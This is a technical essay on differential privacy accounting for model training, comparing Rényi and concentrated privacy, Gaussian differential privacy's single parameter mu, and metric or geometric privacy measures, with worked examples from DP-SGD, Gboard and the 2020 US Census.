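Mironov's proof allows training steps to depend on earlier ones. If the second step has divergence at most gamma whatever the first step produced, then gamma can be factored out of the calculation as a constant. A run of k identical full-batch steps has a total budget of k × rho. This loses no information, because k steps with noise multiplier sigma have exactly the same budget curve as one step with noise multiplier sigma/√k.

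Additivity also solves the problem of the hospital that trains two models on the same patients. An outsider can add the rho values published for the two models, or add their Rényi bounds order by order if both lists use the same orders. These lists can be short. Mironov combined up to 100 rounds of a mechanism that used Gaussian noise, Laplace noise and randomized response (giving a true yes-or-no answer with a set probability and the opposite answer otherwise) in each round. The bounds he got from 13 fixed orders between 1.5 and infinity were nearly identical to those from the best possible order.

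### Converting to epsilon and delta

Many readers and regulators expect an epsilon and a delta, so the last step is usually a conversion. The simplest uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average. The privacy loss exceeds epsilon exactly when e^((alpha − 1) × loss) exceeds e^((alpha − 1) × epsilon). Under rho-zCDP the average of the first quantity is at most e^((alpha − 1) × rho × alpha), so

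probability that loss > epsilon ≤ e^((alpha − 1) × (rho × alpha − epsilon))

It is enough for the right-hand side to equal delta. Solving for epsilon gives

epsilon = rho × alpha + ln(1/delta)/(alpha − 1)

Raising the order increases the first term and shrinks the second. The best order is alpha = 1 + √(ln(1/delta)/rho), and substituting it gives the standard formula:

epsilon = rho + 2 × √(rho × ln(1/delta))

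One value of rho thus gives an epsilon for every delta. With rho = 0.125 and delta = 10^-5, the best order is about 10.6 and epsilon is 2.52. The exact privacy profile of that Gaussian release gives 1.99, so the conversion overstates epsilon by about a quarter.

Some of the waste comes from treating every loss above epsilon as a complete failure. In 2020 Clément Canonne, Gautam Kamath and Thomas Steinke derived a tighter conversion from the exact requirement on delta. The quantity averaged there, max(0, 1 − e^(epsilon − loss)), never exceeds

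c × e^((alpha − 1) × (loss − epsilon)), where c = (1/alpha) × (1 − 1/alpha)^(alpha − 1)

Markov's inequality in effect uses c = 1. At order 10 the correct constant is 0.039, which makes delta about 26 times smaller for the same epsilon. For a mechanism with Rényi bound gamma at order alpha, the result is

epsilon = gamma + ln(1 − 1/alpha) + (ln(1/delta) − ln(alpha))/(alpha − 1)

For the example this gives 2.17.

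In *Three Variants of Differential Privacy*, Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest epsilon that a Rényi bound at a single order can guarantee. They credit Borja Balle and colleagues with a bound equivalent to their own. They proved that the worst case can always be found by considering only mechanisms with two possible outputs. This reduces the search over all mechanisms to a minimisation over a single probability, which a computer can solve to any accuracy. They also derived a formula for small values of gamma, the limit on the Rényi divergence. The earlier bound is poor there because it can still give a positive epsilon as gamma falls to zero, although a mechanism with zero divergence reveals nothing.

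A better conversion from Rényi to (epsilon, delta) privacy allows more training under the same guarantee. Asoodeh and colleagues first compared conversions for Gaussian steps with a noise multiplier of 20 and delta = 10^-5. Their method lowered epsilon by as much as 0.75 for runs of up to 1,000 steps, and it allowed about 100 more steps for any epsilon above 6. At epsilon = 6, the limit rose from roughly 500 steps to 600. In a second comparison, with random batches, sigma = 4 and a sampling rate of one in a thousand, their method often allowed over a hundred more full passes through the data. The extra steps need no change to the noise because the older conversion overstated the privacy loss.

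### The moments accountant and random batches

Rényi accounting entered machine learning as the moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues, which tracks the logarithm of the average of e^(k × loss) for a range of k. That logarithm is k times the Rényi divergence of order k + 1. The accountant computes it for one step, multiplies by the number of steps, applies the Markov conversion at each order and reports the smallest epsilon. Abadi and colleagues used the Rényi divergence as an internal tool, and Mironov later proposed it as a privacy definition.

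The hard part is the calculation for one step when batches are random. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, gave an exact method. As in FFT accounting, the comparison is between plain noise and the mixture that random sampling produces. They prove that the divergence is always larger when the mixture is the true distribution, so the program needs to check only one direction. The likelihood ratio of the mixture is 1 − q + q × r, where r is the ratio for a step without sampling. For a whole-number order, expanding (1 − q + q × r)^alpha gives alpha + 1 terms, and the average of each over plain noise has a closed form:

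S = sum over k from 0 to alpha of (alpha choose k) × (1 − q)^(alpha − k) × q^k × e^((k² − k)/(2 × sigma²))

divergence(alpha) = ln(S)/(alpha − 1)

Fractional orders need a convergent infinite series. At order 2 the sum is 1 + q² × (e^(1/sigma²) − 1), so the privacy loss per step falls with the square of the sampling rate. Using each example in one batch out of a hundred, instead of in every batch, reduces the privacy loss per step by a factor of about 10,000, while the run needs only a hundred times as many steps to use each example equally often.

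This saving disappears at high orders. With sigma = 4, the formula gives:

| Order alpha | Divergence, every example in the batch | Divergence, sampling rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0000064 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.000105 |
| 300 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 1,000 | 31.3 | 26.6 |

At high orders, the Rényi divergence depends almost entirely on the rare case in which Jane Smith's record enters the batch and the noise doesn't hide it. Sampling makes that case a hundred times less likely, but the output still reveals just as much when it happens. The last term of the formula's sum contains both q^alpha and e^((alpha² − alpha)/(2 × sigma²)). As alpha increases, the first factor shrinks, but the second eventually grows much faster than the first shrinks.

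Zero-concentrated privacy (zCDP) does not reflect the privacy gained from random batches, because its bound must hold at every order alpha. As alpha rises, the ratio of the divergence to alpha climbs towards 1/(2 × sigma²), the value without sampling. The sampled mechanism satisfies zCDP with rho equal to that value, since mixing in plain noise can never increase the divergence, but no smaller rho is valid. Mironov and colleagues write that the mechanism does not satisfy zCDP, which is strictly true only for those smaller values of rho.

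Mark Bun, Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Thomas Steinke repaired this in 2018 with truncated concentrated differential privacy. A mechanism satisfies it with parameters rho and omega if

divergence(alpha) ≤ rho × alpha for every alpha between 1 and omega

Rho can be small if the privacy bound only has to hold up to a limited order. For batches of fixed size, a bound of 6 × q² × alpha/sigma² has been proved for orders alpha up to (sigma²/2) × ln(1/q), provided that q is at most 0.1 and sigma is at least √5. For independently drawn batches, Mironov and colleagues proved a bound of 2 × q² × alpha/sigma² over a limited range of orders, provided that q is at most 0.2 and sigma is at least 4. With q = 0.01 and sigma = 4, their conditions allow orders up to about 14.

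Abadi and colleagues used those same settings to illustrate the moments accountant over 10,000 steps. The choice of measure changes the result greatly:

| Method, 10,000 steps with q = 0.01 and sigma = 4 | Total rho | Epsilon at delta = 10^-5, Markov conversion |
|---|---|---|
| zCDP | 312.5 | 432 |
| Truncated concentrated privacy, from the bound of Mironov and colleagues | 0.125 (orders up to 14) | 2.52 |
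| Exact Rényi divergence at the best order | none needed | 1.26 |

Abadi and colleagues reported the same epsilon of 1.26 in 2016, compared with 9.34 from advanced composition. Truncated concentrated privacy achieves most of this improvement with only two numbers, but it works best for long runs. For a single step with these settings, the ideal order would be far above 14, the highest order allowed. Converting at order 14 gives an epsilon of about 0.89, even though the step reveals almost nothing.

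The closed formulas also don't cover many real schedules. Schedule B's sampling rate of 0.33 is too high for either formula, and VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is too low. Engineers can still compute the exact divergence at each order, as Rényi accountants do, and Mironov and colleagues released an open-source program for this.

### Exact values for other mechanisms

A project that trains a model may also publish noisy counts about the same patients or choose its settings with a private selection method. Adding these to one total requires a value of rho for each. Bun and Steinke proved that any purely epsilon-private mechanism has a rho of at most epsilon²/2, which is safe but often too high. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, worked out the smallest valid rho for several common mechanisms:

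| Mechanism | Smallest valid rho | Value at epsilon = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst purely private mechanism (credited to Steinke) | epsilon × tanh(epsilon/2) | 0.462 |
| Laplace noise | epsilon + e^(−epsilon) − 1 | 0.368 |
| RAPPOR, once used to collect browsing data in Chrome | epsilon × tanh(epsilon/4) | 0.245 |
| Worst bounded-range mechanism | epsilon/(e^epsilon − 1) + ln((e^epsilon − 1)/epsilon) − 1 | 0.123 |

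Bounded-range mechanisms include the exponential mechanism, a standard way of choosing privately from a list of options. The formula for Laplace noise confirms a conjecture from 2022. At epsilon = 1, the formula gives a value about a quarter below the older general bound of 0.5, though the two are nearly equal when epsilon is small.

In every row of the table, the constraint on rho is tightest as alpha approaches 1, so the smallest valid rho equals the worst-case mean privacy loss. But for randomized response with many possible answers, the constraint is tightest at a higher order, and Harrison and Manurangsi have exact values only for up to six answers. The figures for Gaussian noise stay the same because their rho was already exact.

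### Gboard's published rho

Google reports rho for the language models that suggest the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. The company trains them by federated learning, in which phones compute model updates from their owners' typing and send only the updates to a server. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) dates the first production model with a formal guarantee to February 2022. That model predicted words for Spanish-language users and had rho = 0.81, where the protected unit was everything one user contributed. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty deployed models with rho between 0.2 and 2. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by Ted, reports that more recent models have reached values between 0.014 and 0.15.

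Rho suits these models because of how they are trained. Google cannot draw phones uniformly at random, so it uses DP-FTRL, whose guarantee does not depend on random sampling. Sampling therefore gives no privacy gain to account for, so zCDP loses nothing. The choice of conversion also affects how private the same model appears. At delta = 10^-10, a rho of 0.81 converts to an epsilon of 9.4 by the Markov formula and 8.9 by the tighter one.

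The US Census Bureau also measures privacy loss in rho, and used a value of 2.63 for the redistricting data from its 2020 census. Its neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, which can double the sensitivity compared with adding or removing a record. Because rho grows with the square of the sensitivity, it can be four times as large for the same noise. Values of rho are comparable only if they use the same neighbouring relation and protected unit.

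### Can anyone interpret rho?

The main objection to Rényi privacy, as Asoodeh and colleagues state it, is that it lacks an operational meaning. A patient can apply an epsilon directly to the probability of any outcome, which is harder to do with a Rényi divergence of order 10.

A Rényi bound limits the average factor by which the published model shifts an attacker's odds, and its order determines how heavily the worst cases count. If the bound at order 2 is gamma, Markov's inequality implies that the odds rise by more than a factor of b with probability at most e^gamma/b. This holds for every b, so it covers every level of harm, whereas delta covers only one.

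Mironov gives a more practical reading, in terms of the chance of a bad outcome. If an event has probability p when the hospital trains without Jane Smith's record, then with her record its probability is at most

(e^gamma × p)^((alpha − 1)/alpha)

Under a Rényi bound of 0.1 at order 10, an event with probability 0.5 can rise to at most 0.586, and one with probability 0.001 to at most 0.00218. The bound allows a larger relative increase for rarer events, so a patient has to estimate the baseline risk before judging the added risk. Mironov concedes that this makes the guarantee harder to use than pure differential privacy. He argues that (epsilon, delta) privacy has a hidden difficulty of its own, because the reader must find the best of many valid pairs for the risk in question. For events rarer than delta, the pair may allow an enormous relative increase that the Rényi bound rules out.

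With zCDP the reader need not choose an order either. Putting gamma = rho × alpha into Mironov's inequality and minimising over alpha gives, whenever ln(1/p) is larger than rho,

new probability ≤ p × e^(2 × √(rho × ln(1/p)) − rho)

If Jane Smith again faces a 1 percent chance of a higher insurance premium when the hospital leaves out her record, including her record in the Gaussian release with rho = 0.125 can raise that chance to at most 4.0 percent. With rho = 0.81, the value for the first Gboard model, a 1 percent risk can rise to at most about 21 percent. Neither limit needs a delta or includes an allowance for total failure.

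Asoodeh and colleagues give a third interpretation by converting a Rényi bound into limits on an attacker's false positive and false negative rates. So the objection is wrong that the measures have no meaning, though it has some force as a complaint about convenience and precision. For the same Gaussian release, the exact trade-off curve limits the 1 percent risk to 3.4 percent, while the calculation from rho limits it to 4.0 percent. The second limit is looser because it comes from an inequality about averages that must hold for every mechanism with the same divergences, including some that allow a higher risk. Bun and Steinke left open how much stronger a rho-zCDP guarantee is than the (epsilon, delta) pairs it implies.

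## The case for a single Gaussian parameter

Rho limits averages of the privacy loss, and converting those averages back into attack rates loses some precision. Dong and colleagues avoid this by defining privacy in terms of the trade-off curve. They also prove that the curve for a mechanism made of many small private steps approaches a particular shape, determined by a single number called mu. Gomez and colleagues want papers on noisy training to report mu instead of epsilon and delta.

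### From a curve to one number

The general definition is f-differential privacy (f-DP), whose parameter is a whole function f. A mechanism is f-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, its trade-off curve lies on or above f at every false positive rate. (epsilon, delta)-privacy is the special case in which f is made of straight segments.

Dong and colleagues prefer curves to divergences because of a theorem by David Blackwell. If the curve of mechanism A lies on or below the curve of mechanism B, then some random procedure turns A's outputs into outputs distributed exactly like B's on both datasets. Anyone who sees A's output can therefore learn at least as much about Jane Smith's membership as they could from B's. Comparing Rényi divergences does not justify the same conclusion.

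Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) uses the curve for two bell curves. Imagine that the attacker receives one number with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 if the hospital left out Jane Smith's record and at mu if it used the record. The attacker says she is in the data when the number exceeds a threshold. For a false positive rate of a, the threshold has to be Φ⁻¹(1 − a), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If her record was used, the number falls below that threshold with probability

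G(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − mu)

A mechanism is mu-GDP if its trade-off curve lies on or above G_mu, the curve for distinguishing N(0, 1) from N(mu, 1). Dong and colleagues consider mu of 0.5 or less reasonably private and mu = 1 borderline. They call mu = 3 basically non-private, since an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7 percent. At mu = 6, both can be as low as 0.1 percent.

For a Gaussian release, the curve G is exact at every false positive rate. As before, mu is the ratio of sensitivity to noise, so a full-batch step of DP-SGD has mu = 1/sigma.

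### Adding up the steps

Gaussian guarantees combine by a short rule:

total mu = √(mu₁² + mu₂² + … + mu_k²)

The mu values combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each release shifts the attacker's evidence along its own axis, by mu₁ on the first, mu₂ on the second and so on. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, only the straight-line distance between the two centres matters. Schedule A has 100 steps with mu = 0.1 each, for a total of 1. A hospital that publishes two models trained on the same patients, with mu = 0.6 and mu = 0.8, also has a total of 1.

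A Gaussian release has rho = mu²/2, so adding the squares of the mu values is the same calculation as adding the values of rho. However, *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021) notes that every GDP mechanism satisfies zCDP but that the converse fails, so a published rho cannot in general be converted to a mu.

When batches are random, the curve for a sampled step is roughly a weighted average of G, with weight q, and the straight line 1 − a. This average is not a Gaussian curve for any mu. Dong and colleagues give an exact rule for combining curves of any shape, but they found it cumbersome to compute over a long training run.

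They proved a central limit theorem to get around this. Under the ordinary theorem, a sum of many small independent quantities is approximately normal, whatever their distributions. The total privacy loss of a long run is such a sum, and a normal privacy loss corresponds to a Gaussian trade-off curve. As the number of steps grows and each step becomes more private, the curve of the whole run approaches G, with mu equal to twice the mean of the total loss divided by its standard deviation. This holds only if no single step contributes a noticeable share of the total.

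Convergence can be fast. When Dong and colleagues combined ten purely private steps, each with epsilon = 1/√10 (about 0.32), the exact curve was within 0.013 of the Gaussian curve for mu = 1 at every point. Because of this theorem, their *Rejoinder* (2021) to comments on the work calls GDP the "canonical single-parameter family" of privacy definitions based on trade-off curves.

### How the limit formula understates privacy loss

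For DP-SGD the theorem leads to a formula that fits on one line. When q is small, the privacy loss of a sampled step is close to q × (r − 1), where r is again the likelihood ratio without sampling. Its variance is then about q² × (e^(1/sigma²) − 1), and adding this up over T steps gives

mu ≈ q × √(T × (e^(1/sigma²) − 1))

Zhiqi Bu and colleagues published this approximation in 2020, and some privacy accountants used it to compute guarantees. Gopi and colleagues tested such an accountant with q = 0.001, sigma = 0.8 and delta = 10^-7. Its epsilon was well below the true value, while a Rényi accountant's was well above it.

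With those settings and 1,000 steps, the formula gives mu = 0.061, which converts to epsilon = 0.27 at delta = 10^-7. A simple attack shows that this epsilon is too low. Suppose the attacker knows every other record, subtracts their contributions from each noisy sum, and measures what remains along Jane Smith's gradient. The attacker says she is in the data if any of the 1,000 values exceeds 4.9 clipping norms. This happens in about 0.45 runs per million without her record and 1.00 per million with it. The reported guarantee would allow at most 0.69 per million with her record, so the true epsilon at this delta is at least 0.68.

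The central limit theorem describes the middle of the loss distribution well, but a small delta depends on the far tail. Here her record enters one batch on average over the whole run, and that batch can shift the evidence by 1.25 standard deviations, so the total loss is far from a sum of many tiny contributions.

Dong and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem with an explicit error term, which gives a valid guarantee for a finite number of steps. The error typically shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of steps, and they note that 1/√50 is still about 0.14. An error of that size is too large to give a useful bound on an attacker who works at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

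### Fitting mu to the exact curve

Gomez and colleagues use a Gaussian curve without relying on the limit argument. They run a numerical accountant, such as the one by Doroshenko and colleagues, to compute the trade-off curve of the actual noise schedule. This curve consists of straight segments joined at corners. They then look for the highest Gaussian curve that stays on or below the computed curve everywhere.

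Only the corners need checking, because a Gaussian curve is convex and so cannot rise above a straight segment whose two ends it does not exceed. For a corner with false positive rate a and false negative rate b, the formula for G can be solved for mu:

mu needed at this corner = Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Φ⁻¹(b)

The largest of these values is the mu to report. The fitted curve may overstate the privacy loss, but it never understates it at any point the accountant has computed. The calculation takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

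The last step, which Gomez and colleagues treat as optional, is to measure how much the single number leaves out. They use the regret, a measure from work by Georgios Kaissis and colleagues. The exact curve lies above the reported curve, and the regret is the smallest amount by which the exact curve must shift both left and down so that no part of it remains above the reported one. If the curves coincide, the regret is zero.

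Suppose an attacker starts with some belief about whether Jane Smith is in the data and wants to be wrong as rarely as possible. The reported curve gives a lower bound on the attacker's error rate, and the regret is the most this bound can fall below the true one, whatever the starting belief. The reported curve can also overstate the attacker's advantage, which is the largest possible gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate, by at most twice the regret. With a regret of 0.01, a true advantage of 30 percentage points would appear as 32 at most.

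Gomez and colleagues regard mu as an essentially complete description when the regret is below 0.01. They computed the regret for 400, 1,000 and 2,000 steps over a range of noise multipliers and sampling rates. Adding steps or noise always reduced the regret, but raising the sampling rate could increase or reduce it. From these results they derive the rule of thumb that the regret is below 0.01 when sigma is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps.

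Schedule B falls well inside the rule, with mu = 1.57 and a regret of about 0.001. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is far outside it, so its 100,000 steps do not guarantee a good fit, and checking the fit would require computing the regret. The rule was observed in a set of calculations and has not been proved as a theorem. It assumes independently drawn batches and neighbours that differ by adding or removing an example.

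### From mu to attack rates

A reader who knows mu can calculate the limit on any membership test. Gomez and colleagues tabulate the highest possible true positive rate, the share of members an attacker correctly identifies. The last column gives the matching epsilon from *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026).

| mu | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest true positive rate at 10% false positives | Epsilon at delta = 10^-5 |
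|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 15.1% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 21.7% | 2 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 38.9% | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 20.4% | 58.6% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 37.2% | 76.4% | 10 |

The same figures apply to attacks that infer an attribute or reconstruct a record, where the false positive rate is the attacker's chance of success without the model. If someone could guess Jane Smith's diagnosis with a 10 percent chance beforehand, a model with mu = 1 can raise that chance to at most 38.9 percent. A 1 percent risk that her insurance premium goes up can rise to at most 9.2 percent.

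Pure differential privacy limits the increase in any event's probability to a factor of e^epsilon, but the Gaussian definition has no single limit that holds for every event. At mu = 1, the true positive rate can be 9 times the false positive rate if the false positive rate is 1 percent, and 55 times if it is one in 100,000. Anyone choosing mu therefore has to decide how rare an event can be and still matter.

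For people who already have a pure epsilon in mind, Kulynych and Honkela choose the mu that would give an attacker the same success, which they measure in several ways. For epsilon = 1, matching the ratio of true to false positives gives mu = 0.40 at a false positive rate of 1 percent and 0.23 at one in 100,000. They recommend mu = epsilon/5 as a cautious general rule, or epsilon/3 where very rare events can be ignored.

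### The census as a test outside machine learning

The US Census Bureau's TopDown algorithm, like the noisy training of a neural network, relies on many Gaussian releases. According to *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022), it replaced the Bureau's practice from 1990 to 2010 of swapping records between households. The algorithm adds whole-number noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution to population counts at each geographic level, from the nation down to the block. It then adjusts the counts so that they are consistent and never negative.

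Buxin Su, Weijie Su and Chendi Wang computed the trade-off curve for this system in 2024. Their code took more than nine hours on 96 virtual processors. Gomez and colleagues repeated the analysis in a few seconds on a laptop and found that a Gaussian curve with mu = 2.702 closely fits the trade-off curve. With this single parameter, it is easy to see that the guarantee is weak. An attacker who knows everyone else's answers could identify up to 65 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and up to 92 percent at 10 percent.

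The exact value mu = 2.702 depends on assumptions that the original team has since dropped. In *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026), Su, Su and Wang explain that the earlier analysis treated neighbours as differing by an added or removed person and assumed equal noise across queries. The Bureau defines neighbours as differing by a replacement, and its noise varies between queries, so the value may not hold under the Bureau's definition.

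Their new method handles both features and takes half an hour of processor time for each allocation of the privacy budget, down from about 1,000 hours. They found that the Bureau could cut the variance of its noise by 15 to 25 percent while keeping the privacy guarantee it had derived from zCDP. Less noise would give more accurate figures for redistricting and distributing federal funds. They also prove that sums of discrete Gaussian noise never match the continuous curve exactly, though the gap shrinks as the number of releases grows. These results support reporting from the exact curve, but also show that a close Gaussian fit cannot replace exact accounting when the required error is as small as 10^-25.

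### Where mu fits badly

Randomized response has a trade-off curve with one sharp corner. For epsilon = 1, the smallest valid mu is 1.23. The Gaussian curve for this mu touches the exact curve at the corner but is much too low elsewhere. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the attacker can identify at most 2.7 percent of members, while the Gaussian bound would allow 13.7 percent. The regret is 0.058, nearly six times the recommended limit.

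This example also shows why the epsilon/5 rule is unsafe for converting an existing guarantee. For epsilon = 1, the rule gives mu = 0.2, but a mechanism known only to be purely private with epsilon = 1 is guaranteed no better than mu = 1.23. Kulynych and Honkela's rule helps choose a budget for a new mechanism.

Some mechanisms have no finite mu. Under any Gaussian curve with finite mu, an attacker who makes no false positives must miss every member. But a mechanism that reveals membership with probability delta lets the attacker identify a fraction delta of members with no false positives. The hypothetical hardware fault in schedule B would therefore make the schedule's mu infinite.

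Other methods do not yet have a known general description by trade-off curves. Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, notes this gap for noisy-max methods, which add noise to the score of each option and publish only the winner. He names them as a key component of PATE, a family of training algorithms. The same gap exists for propose-test-release and for smooth sensitivity, which sets the noise according to the data. In all these cases, Gomez and colleagues advise reporting the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the privacy profile or a value of rho, along with the usual epsilon and delta.

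For DP-SGD on schedule B, a mu of 1.57 does not hold under the strict definition of mu-GDP. Every mu-GDP mechanism has a rho of at most mu²/2, so this mu would imply a rho of at most about 1.2. But random sampling does not reduce the smallest valid rho, which for schedule B is 2,000/(2 × 9.4²), or about 11.3. Its mu therefore cannot be lower than 4.76, the value for 2,000 full-batch steps.

The conflict comes from events too rare for the accountant's finite grid to represent. The strict value reflects the possibility that Jane Smith's record enters all 2,000 batches, which has probability about 10^-969. No attacker could exploit this, and 1.57 remains a sound summary of realistic risk. But the guarantee holds only down to the smallest false positive rate the accountant resolves, so 1.57 carries a small unstated allowance similar to a delta.

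### Is it two parameters again?

Gomez and colleagues report two common reactions to their proposal. One is that GDP holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps, which was a fair criticism of the 2020 formula but does not apply to a mu fitted to the accountant's curve. The other is that mu with a regret is just another two-parameter guarantee, like epsilon with a delta. They reply that regret and delta have different roles. An epsilon is meaningless without its delta, and two epsilons are comparable only at the same delta. A fitted mu is meaningful on its own, and the regret only indicates how much better the true protection might be.

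The reply is right about guarantees, but Gomez and colleagues also describe values of mu as directly comparable across all mechanisms, which is true of the mechanisms themselves only when the regret is low. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, an attacker can identify up to 9.2 percent of members under schedule A but only 2.7 percent under randomized response with epsilon = 1. Yet randomized response has the higher mu, 1.23 compared with 1, which makes it appear less private.

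## The case for geometric measures

"Geometric differential privacy" has no single standard definition. Researchers who call a privacy measure geometric may mean that it uses a distance between data records or between output distributions, or that it applies to outputs in a curved space. The word also appears in work that defines no new measure. Liang's *Differential Privacy for Geometric Data* uses it to describe the data. Hardt and Talwar's *On the Geometry of Differential Privacy* relates the noise needed for a set of queries to the geometry of that set. The geometric mechanism adds noise drawn from a distribution on the whole numbers.

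The best-developed argument for a geometric measure is that it can use the distance between records to give a stronger guarantee for similar ones. Epsilon, rho and mu all describe the worst pair of neighbouring datasets. Suppose an attacker already knows that a hospital trained a model on Jane Smith's record and wants to find out whether her blood pressure was 130 or 135. The two possible records are almost identical, and training on either may give almost the same model. But if neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, a single mu also has to cover swaps between the most different records possible.

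### Distance between records

Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2013 under the name d-privacy, and most researchers now call it metric differential privacy. Xie, Yu and colleagues, in *SoK*, their 2026 survey of the field, define it by a bound that must hold for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every set E of outputs:

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^(epsilon × d(x, x′)) × P[M(x′) ∈ E]

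The designer chooses the distance d. If d counts the records in which two datasets differ, the definition reduces to pure differential privacy.

The idea became established in location services, where a phone adds noise to its position before sending a request. Ordinary differential privacy would require a reported position to be almost as likely from another country as from the next street, which would make the report useless. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012) lets the user choose a radius and a level of privacy within it, and sets epsilon to the level divided by the radius. A level of 1 within 200 metres gives an epsilon of 0.005 per metre. The likelihood ratio between two positions 200 metres apart is then at most about 2.7, but it can reach 148 at one kilometre and 22,000 at two. The service may learn the user's district, but it can't be confident about the building.

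This epsilon has a unit, unlike the ordinary one. A value of 0.005 per metre is the same guarantee as 5 per kilometre, so an epsilon published without its distance and unit cannot be interpreted.

The original definition suits long computations badly. Under a fixed distance, the epsilons of successive releases simply add up, as in basic composition. *Concentrated Geo-Privacy* (2023) proves that nothing like advanced composition is possible for it, even with a delta. The paper proposes a concentrated version instead. In the notation of Liang, Shu and Yi (2026), in *Function Privatization in the Local Model*, it requires, for every order alpha above 1,

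divergence(alpha) ≤ alpha × rho × d(x, x′)²

A geometric form of zCDP lets the privacy budget grow with the square of the distance between inputs. The values of rho add up over successive releases, even if later releases depend on earlier ones. If the true answer changes by at most K per unit of distance, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of K/√(2 × rho) is enough.

The concentrated version also needs much less noise in high dimensions. For an output with m coordinates, the typical length of the noise is proportional to m for the standard noise used with the original definition, and to √m for Gaussian noise. With comparable settings and a million parameters, the Gaussian noise is a thousand times smaller.

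### Similar patients under the same noise

So far, engineers have mostly applied metric privacy to machine learning before training. They add noise once to the inputs, such as the numerical representations of words, and then train as usual. Xie and colleagues know of no metric version of DP-SGD that scales the noise on each gradient update to a distance. *Applying Directional Noise to Deep Learning* (2022) comes close. It replaces Gaussian noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction, with noise designed to preserve the direction of the gradients, an idea it takes from metric privacy. Interpreting a distance between gradients in terms of patients still requires relating the gradients to records.

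Xie and colleagues see composition as the main obstacle to a metric version of DP-SGD, because the total epsilon of T identical steps grows with T rather than √T. The concentrated version of metric privacy removes this obstacle for Gaussian noise. Ordinary full-batch DP-SGD already satisfies this concentrated definition whenever similar records have similar gradients.

Suppose that at every step the gradients of two examples differ by at most L times the distance between the examples. Clipping never moves two gradients further apart, so replacing one example with the other changes the clipped sum by at most L × d. The change also cannot exceed 2C, the ordinary limit for a replacement. Dividing by the noise and combining k full-batch steps by the Pythagorean rule gives

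mu(d) ≤ (√k / sigma) × min(L × d/C, 2)

Logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum of features, is an example. Suppose the hospital scales each patient's features to a vector x of length at most 1, and let y be 1 for patients with heart disease and 0 for the others. If the model predicts a probability p, the gradient is (p − y) × x. Its length is at most 1, so C = 1 leaves every gradient unchanged. For two patients with the same diagnosis, differentiating the gradient with respect to x gives L = 1 + W/4, where W is the maximum length of the weight vector. The program can enforce W = 4 by shrinking the noisy weights after each step, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee. L is then 2.

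Under schedule A, which has 100 full-batch steps with sigma = 10, the factor √k/sigma equals 1. The attacker knows everything except which of two possible records the hospital used for Jane Smith. The last column gives the highest possible chance of recognising one version when the attacker wrongly reports it in 1 percent of the other cases:

| The two possible records | Largest gradient difference | mu for the run | Highest chance of recognition |
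|---|---|---|---|
| Features 0.1 apart, same diagnosis | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| Features 0.5 apart, same diagnosis | 1 | 1 | 9.2% |
| Same features, different diagnosis | 1 | 1 | 9.2% |
| Any two records | 2 | 2 | 37.2% |

The hospital adds the same noise in every row. An ordinary report under replacement would give only the last row, although the noise protects small details of Jane Smith's record much more strongly. Reporting mu as a function of distance adds this information and keeps the ordinary guarantee, because the clipping bound still holds for records that are far apart.

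The table adds no information about membership, because distance is not defined between a missing record and one that is present. The ordinary guarantee for adding or removing an example still applies to membership.

Extending the example to neural networks is difficult because a finite L must hold at every set of parameters that training might reach. Even in logistic regression, L grows with the weights. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. Two nearly identical records can fall on opposite sides of a threshold and have very different gradients. No finite L covers such jumps, so only the clipping bound is left. Networks with smooth units avoid the jumps, but a valid L for a deep network may be so large that it improves on the clipping bound only for nearly identical records.

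Random batches add another difficulty because the standard formula for the privacy gained from sampling assumes the same epsilon for every pair of neighbours, whereas metric privacy assigns a different epsilon to each distance. When Jane Smith's record enters a batch only with probability q, the output distribution depends on the length of her gradient as well as on its distance from the alternative. Xie and colleagues found no published systematic analysis of sampling under metric privacy. Schedule B therefore has no established method for converting distances between images into values of mu.

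### Spending the distance on less noise

Engineers can also use a distance between records to reduce the noise. In *Ball Differential Privacy*, Margaryan and Gupta (2026) fix a radius r and require the usual (epsilon, delta) guarantee only when a record is replaced with another within that radius. Their reason is that membership is often not secret. A patient may have told people she took part in a study and still want to keep the contents of her record private. The threat is then an attacker who has narrowed her record down to a few plausible candidates and tries to reconstruct it.

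Ball-DP applies one epsilon to all pairs of records within a chosen radius of each other and makes no requirement for pairs farther apart. Unlike metric privacy, it does not require the guarantee to strengthen as two records get closer. If the radius is large enough to include every possible pair of records, Ball-DP becomes ordinary differential privacy under replacement.

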